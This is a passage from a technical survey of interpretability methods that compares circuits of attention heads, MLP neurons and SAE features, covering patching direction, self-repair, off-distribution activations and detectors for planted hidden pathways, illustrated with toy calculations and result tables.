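In their paired agreement experiments, Arora and colleagues selected neurons and features with partner sentences but tested them with means. This mismatch probably did little to distort the results. In a balanced set of singular and plural sentences, information unrelated to number tends to cancel out of the average logit difference, and Méloux and colleagues found nearly the same agreement circuits with partners as with means. However, their circuits consist of connections between heads and MLP blocks, so this result is only indirect evidence about neurons and features.

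Researchers could measure the effect of mismatched selection and testing by choosing circuits at each level with matched pairs and with means, then testing each circuit both ways. This gives four scores per level at each circuit size. The two scores that use the same method for selection and testing allow a fair comparison between levels, and the other two show how much each level's score drops when the methods differ. If features need fewer units when pairs are used throughout and neurons need fewer when web-text means are used throughout, the results don't contradict each other, because the circuits have different tasks. With pairs they only have to distinguish "are" from "is", while with web-text means they may also have to determine that a verb comes next.

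## Choosing what to ablate and in which direction to patch

Even with a fixed pair of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", researchers can run several experiments on the same circuit. They can overwrite the circuit's activations or those of everything outside it (the complement). They can also patch in either direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, and denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric. Noising shows which activations the model needs to maintain a behaviour, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it.

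### Four tests of one circuit

Crossing the two choices gives four tests. The table shows what should happen if the circuit really produces the behaviour.

| Direction | Overwrite the circuit | Overwrite the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | The behaviour collapses | The behaviour survives |
| Denoising | The behaviour returns | The behaviour stays absent |

Faithfulness scores come from noising the complement and completeness scores from noising the circuit, although many studies use means instead of corrupted activations.

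Noising the complement and denoising the circuit both seem to test whether the circuit is enough by itself, but they differ in which units can respond. A patched unit holds its stored value, while every other unit computes a new value from its inputs. When a researcher denoises the circuit, the units outside it can respond, so a clean signal can also reach the output through the complement. When the researcher noises the complement, the outside units stay at their corrupted values, and only the circuit can carry the clean signal.

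Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet", one attention head copies "plural" from "keys" to the last token, where one neuron reads it and raises the logit of "are". Someone proposes a circuit that contains only the head.

| Test | Head | Neuron | Model prefers | Circuit passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise the circuit | Singular (patched) | Singular (recomputed) | "is" | Yes |
| Denoise the circuit | Plural (patched) | Plural (recomputed) | "are" | Yes |
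| Noise the complement | Plural (recomputed) | Singular (patched) | "is" | No |
| Denoise the complement | Singular (recomputed) | Plural (patched) | "are" | No |

A circuit that contains only the neuron gives the same four verdicts. A circuit passes all four tests only when it contains both the head and the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of units that the whole signal passes through at some stage. To confirm that a circuit is complete, they recommend noising its complement with corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

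The result also depends on which units can be ablated. If a test leaves all attention heads running, as Arora and colleagues' tests of MLP neurons do, the head belongs to neither the circuit nor the complement, and the neuron would pass all four tests by itself.

Denoising has another weakness when the score is a logit difference. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair. If the corrupted run scores −4.0 and the clean run 4.0, a patch that gives "is" and "are" equal logits scores 0, which counts as restoring 50% of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately to catch this.

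For agreement, the four tests can reduce to two. If the data include every pair in both orders, patching singular activations into the plural run is noising for one order and denoising for the other. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, a complete swap gives −4.0, and noising the circuit gives −2.0. The completeness score is then (−2.0 + 4.0) / 8.0 = 0.25. Denoising the circuit uses the same runs with the labels exchanged, so it restores 6.0 / 8.0 = 0.75. These two numbers always add up to 1, so reporting both adds no evidence. Indirect-object experiments that use ABC sentences lack this symmetry because the corrupted sentence has no correct answer of its own.

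### Two neurons in one block

Patching direction matters most when the effect of one unit depends on another. Consider an MLP block with two relevant neurons, each with an activation of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Let x be the sum of the two activations and y the strength of the behaviour, from 0 to 1. If either neuron is enough, y = min(x, 1), which works like an OR gate. If the behaviour requires both, y = max(x − 1, 0), which works like an AND gate. If each neuron adds half of the behaviour, y = x / 2.

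| Patch | OR | AND | Simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise one neuron (behaviour lost) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise the whole block (behaviour lost) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise one neuron (behaviour restored) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoise the whole block (behaviour restored) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The block scores 1 in every case. In the OR case, each neuron looks irrelevant under noising but as important as the whole block under denoising. In the AND case, these results are reversed.

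One way to measure this is to subtract the two single-neuron effects from their joint effect. For the OR gate, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 under noising and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 under denoising. The AND gate has the opposite signs, and for simple addition the result is always 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching one component generally includes interactions of this kind, which depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the interactions hid some components and inflated the importance of others. They warn that changing the unit of analysis to fix this has predictable failures of its own. In the examples above, patching the whole block removes the interaction between its neurons, but no longer shows which neurons are responsible for the effect.

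An SAE might learn one feature that represents both neurons, with the direction (1, 1). Like the block, this feature would score 1 under both noising and denoising. With an OR gate, noising would therefore rank the feature far above either neuron, while denoising would rank all three equally, even though the model and the SAE would be the same in both experiments.

The direction of patching can also affect whether an attention head appears to matter alongside a neuron. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". The corrupted prompts contain random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, because breaking either one breaks the prediction. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", which the neuron also needs.

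Whether a gate counts as AND or OR depends on which input the researcher calls clean. Suppose two neurons fire on plural subjects and either one is enough to produce "are". They form an OR gate when the plural sentence is the clean input. If the singular sentence is clean instead, the model correctly answers "is" only when both neurons stay off, so the same neurons form an AND gate. In a balanced set of pairs, noising one neuron therefore has no effect on half the sentences and destroys the behaviour on the other half. The average effect is 0.5 for both noising and denoising, the same as if the neurons' contributions simply added. Balanced subject-verb agreement data would thus hide the difference between noising and denoising that exists within each kind of sentence.

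### What circuit searches find

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how these gates affect automatic searches for circuits. Chen and colleagues apply the gates to connections between components. Each gate consists of a receiving unit and the units that feed into it. They call the simple addition case an ADDER gate. Most automatic searches use noising, which is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text.

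They show that noising and denoising can both recover every connection in ADDER gates, but of the two, only noising can do so in AND gates and only denoising in OR gates. They also work out the smallest circuit that would achieve the best faithfulness or completeness.

| Gate | Connections needed for faithfulness | Connections needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All |
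| ADDER | All | All |

In the OR version of the two-neuron block, a circuit containing only one neuron has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness score is also 1, the worst possible, because the other neuron still produces the behaviour when the researcher ablates the circuit. Adding the second neuron fixes the completeness score and leaves faithfulness at 1.

With noising, the search method determines how much of an OR gate ends up in the circuit. ACDC tests connections one at a time. In the example, it would remove the first neuron without any effect, then find that removing the second destroys the behaviour, so it would keep only whichever neuron it tested second. A learned mask also tends to keep one connection, because a second would make the circuit larger without improving the output. Which one it keeps depends on the mask's starting values.

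Attribution patching misses both neurons. It estimates each neuron's effect while the other is still on, at x = 2, where the OR function is flat and its gradient is zero. The gradient is 1 at the corrupted input, where x = 0, so denoising finds both. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions for all three kinds of search in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads.

Their analysis does not cover integrated gradients, which should be less sensitive to direction. If both neurons rise together from 0 to 1 along the path between the two inputs, x rises from 0 to 2. OR has a gradient of 1 only on the first half of the path and AND only on the second, so each neuron scores about 0.5 with either gate. Neuron and feature circuits selected with integrated gradients may therefore miss fewer redundant units than those selected by plain attribution patching.

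Chen and colleagues compared circuit searches in GPT-2 small that used noising, denoising or a combination of the two. The combined version of attribution patching, for example, adds the estimates from both directions. The tasks were predicting indirect objects, the end of a date range, and pronouns that agree with their subject, such as "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They compared circuits of equal size, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections.

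Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was greatest for attribution patching, as the theory predicts. On average, the combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits.

The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. On the agreement task, two 1,000-connection noising circuits found with a learned mask differed in about 108 more places, on average, than two combined circuits did. With attribution patching, the gap was about 6. This fits the explanation that a search chooses arbitrarily among interchangeable connections, since attribution patching tends to miss all of them.

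Chen and colleagues also use the two directions to classify connections. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In the indirect-object circuit, OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads are interchangeable. AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. These labels are only reliable if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND.

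They acknowledge that it is hard to show directly that the combined circuits are better, because they are no more faithful than the noising circuits. Their experiments also cover only attention heads and MLP blocks. These experiments show that patching direction can change which circuit a search finds, but they don't test whether it changes the ranking of heads, neurons and features.

### Backup heads and self-repair

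Trained models contain backup heads, which create something close to an OR gate. A backup head contributes little in the intact model but becomes more active when another head stops working. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three lowers the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss, and their combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs while ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

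*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two other heads, which normally lower the logits of names they attend to. When the name movers are ablated, these heads attend less to the correct name and so suppress it less.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still had a small but noticeable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of the original component's contribution.

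At that rate, a head that contributes 1.0 to the logit difference would seem to contribute only 0.3 when ablated alone. If neurons or features had weaker backups, single-unit noising would underrate heads relative to them. But all these experiments ablate attention heads, so they don't measure how self-repair differs between heads, neurons and features.

Self-repair also affects some of the four tests more than others. Backups outside the circuit can respond when a researcher noises the circuit, which worsens the completeness score. When the researcher noises the complement, the backups stay at their corrupted values and can't respond. A circuit without its backups can therefore have good faithfulness and poor completeness, just like a circuit that includes only one neuron from an OR gate.

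Gong and colleagues propose a way to find the missing heads. Given a set of heads S that has already been identified, they score every other head u by

growth = (effect of ablating u after removing S) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

A head that is important all along scores near zero because its importance cancels out, while a backup scores high. In identifying the known backups in GPT-2 small, this score reached 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score computed from the intact model alone reached 0.67. As a control for general disruption, removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 0.94 to 0.40.

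They then added the eight top-scoring heads to the circuit and compared how removing the name movers affected the circuit and the full model. The gap between the two effects fell from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But ablating the heads chosen this way was much worse at reproducing the effect of ablating the known backups, so a good score on one completeness test doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains the right parts.

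### Heads and MLP blocks against neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, directly compares circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which they call components, with circuits made of MLP activation neurons. They ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

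Li and Subramani scored the units on 1,000 prompts per task, using two attribution methods: relevance patching and a form of integrated gradients called EAP-IG. In their main results, they kept the top 10% of units for each prompt. A task's circuit contains every unit kept for at least half of its prompts.

They tested three properties. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The other two come from zero-ablating the task's circuit on 200 new prompts:

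necessity = (accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / full accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

The random set comes from outside the circuit and should match the circuit's size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. The table gives the median for reuse and averages for the other measures, with the specificity gap in percentage points.

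| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 30.7 |

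Whether component or neuron circuits are better depends on the property being compared. Component circuits are much more consistent across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recur across prompts.

For necessity, the order of the two levels depends on the attribution method used to select the units. Components are slightly ahead with EAP-IG, and neurons are far ahead with relevance patching. The replacement value did not change the order. For the EAP-IG circuits in the table, accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons.

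Some of the difference in reuse comes from the size of the units. If four prompts each depend on a different neuron in the same MLP block, the block appears in all four circuits but each neuron appears in only one. At the threshold of one half, reuse would be 100% for the block and 0% for the neurons. A block can therefore have high reuse even if the computation inside it differs on every prompt.

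Circuit size also affects specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components is 24 units. Under EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these are MLP blocks, out of only 26 in the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuits typically include every MLP block. Zeroing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably damage performance on any task, so a small specificity gap is unsurprising. Gemma's circuits also leave too few MLP blocks for the random set to match the circuit's mix of components, which may inflate the measured necessity of Gemma's component circuits.

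The attribution method changed the component circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined units, while the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task shared only 23%. Relevance patching produced component circuits that overlapped less between tasks, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating random components (necessity of 0.11).

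Li and Subramani looked for task-specific parts by splitting pairs of component circuits into shared and unshared units. They clearly found such parts only for addition, where ablating the units unique to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the shared units did the most damage. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

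### Adding features to the comparison

Li and Subramani also ran a preliminary test of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using EAP-IG and zero ablation. The SAEs were on the residual stream after every layer and had 16 thousand features each. Specificity gaps here are percentages of the model's normal accuracy on each task.

| Measure | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
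| Specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average units in a task's circuit | About 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were about as specific and as necessary as neurons. They were reused more, but most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Using SAEs with 65 thousand features did not increase reuse on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked.

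The indirect-object results show why a circuit shared across prompts can leave out the features that perform the computation of interest. Ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

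Li and Subramani kept every error term at its clean value while they ablated features, which may make the features look less necessary than they are. If a researcher removes a feature in one layer, the clean errors in later layers can still carry some of its information. The errors accounted for between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer.

Feature circuits were about a tenth as large as neuron circuits at similar necessity, but the selection rule already favoured small feature circuits. It selected the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 for each prompt, but only the top 10% of the features that differed between the clean and corrupted inputs, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron circuits for individual prompts were therefore about 8 to 22 times as large before any ablation. Ablating only the 226 highest-ranked neurons would show how much of the tenfold difference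 remains when both levels have the same number of units.

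## Checking whether an ablation produces activations the model never has

An ablation test assumes that the altered model still works roughly as it does on ordinary inputs. Off-distribution activations undermine this assumption. These are internal states, or combinations of states, that the model never reaches on ordinary inputs. Training did not determine how later layers respond to them, so the ablation may lower or even raise performance for reasons unrelated to how the model normally does the task. A comparison of heads, neurons and features is unreliable if ablating one kind of component produces these activations more often than ablating another.

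### A mean that never occurs

Objections to mean ablation often start from the fact that a mean can be a value the unit never takes. Suppose a neuron's activation a is always either 0 or 2, equally often, so its mean is 1. A later unit computes

b = max(0, 0.5 − |a − 1|)

On ordinary inputs, b is always 0. Under mean ablation, a is 1 and b rises to 0.5. If the logit difference falls by 4 when b rises by 1, the ablation lowers the logit difference by 2, even if nothing else in the model uses the neuron's output. Zero ablation and resample ablation would show no effect, because 0 and 2 are both normal values of a.

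A unit like b is easy to build. Three ReLU neurons that read a can produce it between them:

b = max(0, a − 0.5) − 2 max(0, a − 1) + max(0, a − 1.5)

Trained models may or may not contain many such responses. A response that changes smoothly between 0 and 2 would do much less harm.

### Mixed states from smaller units

Resampling gives a single unit a value it really takes, but the problem can return when researchers replace some units and keep others. Suppose two neurons in an MLP block are always equal, at 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the logit difference on a plural sentence is

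m = a₁ + a₂ + k |a₁ − a₂|

The last term is zero on all ordinary inputs, so models with different values of k behave identically on them. Replacing the whole block with its singular value changes the pair from (2, 2) to (0, 0), and both pairs occur on ordinary inputs. Keeping neuron 1 and corrupting neuron 2 gives (2, 0), which never occurs on ordinary inputs.

| k | Full model | Both neurons corrupted | Only neuron 1 kept | Faithfulness of neuron 1 |
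|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The same neuron looks useless, half sufficient or fully sufficient, depending on a term that has no effect when the model runs normally. Mean ablation gives the same three scores. A circuit that contains the whole block scores 1 in every row, and so does a single SAE feature with the direction (1, 1), because both change the two neurons together.

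Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that replacing some coordinates of one of a model's activation vectors with those of another can give a vector the model never produces, unless the set of vectors it does produce contains every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. A disc of radius r centred at the origin fails, because combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies 1.41r from the centre.

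The theorem also applies to attention heads, since their outputs depend on one another. But swapping neurons can create every mixed state that swapping whole blocks can, plus many more. A test of neuron circuits therefore has more ways to produce off-distribution activations than a test of block circuits on the same sentences, and will often give lower scores. This is an inference from the theorem, and a mixed state can also raise a circuit's score, as the last row of the table shows.

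Ablating features avoids this problem to the extent that each feature represents something that varies independently of the rest, but in practice many do not. For example, a feature for the word "parents" should never be active while a feature for plural nouns is off, but a circuit that keeps only the "parents" feature can create that state.

### Turning on thousands of silent features

Mean ablation gives inactive features small nonzero activations. In a large SAE dictionary, this turns on thousands of features at once, which never happens in a normal run, so mean ablation seems especially unnatural there.

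However, later layers receive only the vector that the features add up to. If the test sets every feature outside the circuit C to its mean, and the error term too, that vector is

x_C = mean(x) + Σ(i in C) (fᵢ − mean(fᵢ)) vᵢ

A neuron circuit also starts from the same mean vector and adds the deviations of its own units. The mean already includes the faint activity of the silent features, so the number of silent features is probably not a problem. The risk depends on how the model handles the mean vector and the few deviations that the circuit adds to it. This follows from algebra, and an experiment could still show a difference between the levels.

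The mean vector may itself be unusual. It is never longer than the average length of the activations, and it is much shorter if they point in varied directions. When the ablation covers the whole residual stream, the next normalisation layer will then scale up whatever remains, including the circuit's own contribution.

Setting the features to their means while keeping the error term at its clean value creates a different problem. The error term is the part of the clean activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and this ablation adds it to a reconstruction made from the mean feature values, which produces a mixed state in the same sense as (2, 0).

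### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues use "divergence" for the gap between the activations that an intervention produces and natural ones. They measured it for three kinds of intervention in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding the difference between the average activations of two conditions;
- replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace of the activation, meaning one or more directions in it, and swaps only that part between inputs.

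Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the altered activations would have to move to match the natural set. Two sets of natural activations also differ a little, so they used the distance between two such sets as a baseline. All three interventions exceeded it. In an appendix they define several other measures, including local PCA distance, which is the distance from an altered activation to a flat surface fitted through its nearest natural neighbours.

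They say explicitly that this does not make the methods invalid. Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the result alone:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Even so, the separate products that make up Wh may all have changed. Grant and colleagues point out that this is harmless to a claim about the whole multiplication but may matter to a claim about one of its parts. Comparisons between levels can have this problem, because the same altered state may be harmless to a claim about an MLP block but harmful to a claim about its neurons.

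They call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during the intervention. In one of their constructed networks, three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class B and leaves all three units silent. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But the only unit that fires computes

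max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

and it never fires on a natural input of either class. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the class difference works as expected.

The damage may also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context signal to this network. The same patch still gave A when the signal was below 0.75, but gave the third class when the signal was above 0.75. In normal runs, a signal between 0.75 and 1 would not have changed the answer to the third class.

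Their remedy applies to DAS. While training the subspace, they penalize the distance between the patched activation and a natural target, which is an average of real activations that have the values the patch should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate. In a synthetic task, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspaces worked better on classes outside the training set.

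Grant and colleagues present this as an initial step. The penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Its target is a mean, which could itself be unnatural if the averaged activations form separate clusters. The remedy offers little for circuits of heads or neurons, because those units are fixed and there is no subspace to train.

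### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier described a hidden pathway of this kind in detail. They start from two directions in an activation:

- a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later layers;
- a dormant direction, which would change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

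Neither direction does anything by itself when a researcher patches it. Patching along their diagonal does.

Let the first coordinate be disconnected and the second dormant, with activations (1, 0) on a plural sentence and (−1, 0) on a singular one. Along the unit vector v = (1, 1)/√2, these have the values 1/√2 and −1/√2. Patching the plural value into the singular run adds the difference, √2, times v:

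(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The dormant coordinate was 0 in both runs but is now 1, and the model may switch from "is" to "are". Swapping the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and changed nothing.

The hidden layer of an MLP block has many disconnected directions, which don't affect the block's output. In pythia-1b, the block maps 8,192 hidden coordinates to 2,048 outputs, so at least 6,144 independent directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found an example in the indirect-object task, where DAS picked out a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though earlier analysis had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall. They also used DAS to find another direction for the same position information, and this one held up under further tests. They argue that patching subspaces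 of the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

Another possible explanation is that the layer contains two directions that do carry the information but whose effects cancel, and patching one breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold in general, because their results suggest that every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

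In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how common the illusion is in practice. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Wu and colleagues would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure" in the model. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. A pathway that an intervention can activate is a real property of the weights, but it is poor evidence of how the model handles ordinary sentences.

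Cancelling effects also matter for plain neuron circuits, with no learned subspace. Grant and colleagues give a constructed example with the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), so y is 1 on one and −1 on the other.

| Units swapped | Change in y |
|---|---|
| h₁ | +2 |
| h₂ | −2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 |
| h₃ and h₄ | −2 |
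| All four | −2 |

Swapping h₂ alone reproduces the whole effect, even though h₁ and h₂ cancel exactly and together contribute nothing to the decision. Testing neurons individually would therefore rank h₂ first, while testing the pair as one unit would correctly exclude both. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, though it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

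Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing every learned effect with the effect of swapping the complete activation at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as they do exactly in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a DAS direction to flip the model's judgement of a film review. Patching that direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, most of the excess disappeared.

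Attribution scores also favour units with large effects, so a circuit search may pick units whose influence the rest of the model normally offsets. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the effects of SAE features need not add up to the total effect, but swapping the complete activation is still a valid reference for these features.

### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In a trained model nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

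max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP layer at the last token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's decisions stay the same. One of the two main tasks is subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other is predicting "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

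Liu and Chen then changed the residual stream at one token. In some runs they copied all of it from the partner sentence, and in others they added mean differences or patched DAS directions. Whenever the model gave the partner's answer, they repeated the run with the planted units switched off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the hidden pathway. This test gave them a correct label for every case.

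Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, doesn't use those labels. It records the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile, over natural prompts that produce the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with every one of those neurons held inside its range:

contribution = (logit difference lost through clamping) / (typical natural logit difference)

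Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 3.0, clamping reduces it to 0.5, and the median on natural prompts is 2.5. The contribution is (3.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1.0. In the earlier example of a neuron with mean 1, clamping would force the later unit b back to 0, so the detector would reveal the false effect.

The table shows how well each method identified which successes came from the wrong mechanism. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the four models. The last column uses a variant that first moves later activations onto a surface fitted through nearby natural activations.

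| Task | Planted pathway | Local PCA distance at the patched site | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Some units leave their range | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Agreement | Every neuron stays in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Pronouns | Some units leave their range | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Pronouns | Every neuron stays in range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

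Distance from natural activations often did worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger change. The high scores for clamping deserve somewhat less weight, because holding a silent unit at zero is nearly the same as switching it off, and Liu and Chen treat those cases as a sanity check. The rows where every neuron stays in range are more informative, because only the combination of values is abnormal. In those rows, no method was reliable on both tasks in all models.

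DAS often found the planted pathways by itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, 47% to 76% of its successes on the agreement task relied mainly on planted pathways that push units out of range, compared with at most 7% in GPT-2. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

The same check found few problems in unmodified models. Copying the whole state from the partner sentence never produced a success with a contribution above 1, and at most 0.8% of successes from the other standard interventions had one. The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found or the direction along which activations varied most. On agreement, 49 of the 154 DAS successes then had contributions above 1. Liu and Chen call these candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

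As a positive control, they applied the same threshold to successes known to come from planted pathways. It flagged 80% to 94% of the successes whose pathways pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those whose pathways kept every neuron in range. A result near zero in an unmodified model therefore rules out only pathways that push units out of range. The check also doesn't cover pathways through attention or at other tokens, and clamping can cause later layers to compensate.

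These interventions all act on the residual stream at one token, while a circuit test may replace thousands of separate units throughout the model. We therefore can't assume that the low rates in unmodified models apply to neuron or feature circuits. A mixed state such as (2, 0) passes any range check on the two neurons because 2 and 0 are each normal on their own. Clamping can detect it only if some later unit leaves its range.

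### Whether SAE errors are worse than random errors

Grant and colleagues measured divergent activations, including SAE reconstructions in layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every approximation has some error, so their result does not show whether SAE errors do more damage than their size would suggest. This question matters most for tests that ablate the error terms.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions considerably more. If that held generally, a feature circuit without its error terms would look worse than the loss of information alone could explain.

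Later the same year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim argued that the random errors were too weak a baseline. When they used random changes that better matched how activations naturally vary, the SAE errors no longer looked abnormally harmful. This is plausibly because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, activations hardly vary along most random directions, and later layers hardly respond to changes along them. An SAE error is more likely to lie along directions that the model uses.

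So the damage can be large even though it may be ordinary for an error of that kind. If an SAE misses 10% of the variance, its typical error is about 32% (√0.1) of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. Anyone who ablates the error terms can estimate the damage by running the model on the full reconstruction, with no other ablation, and measuring how much the logit difference falls.

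### Checks to run alongside a comparison

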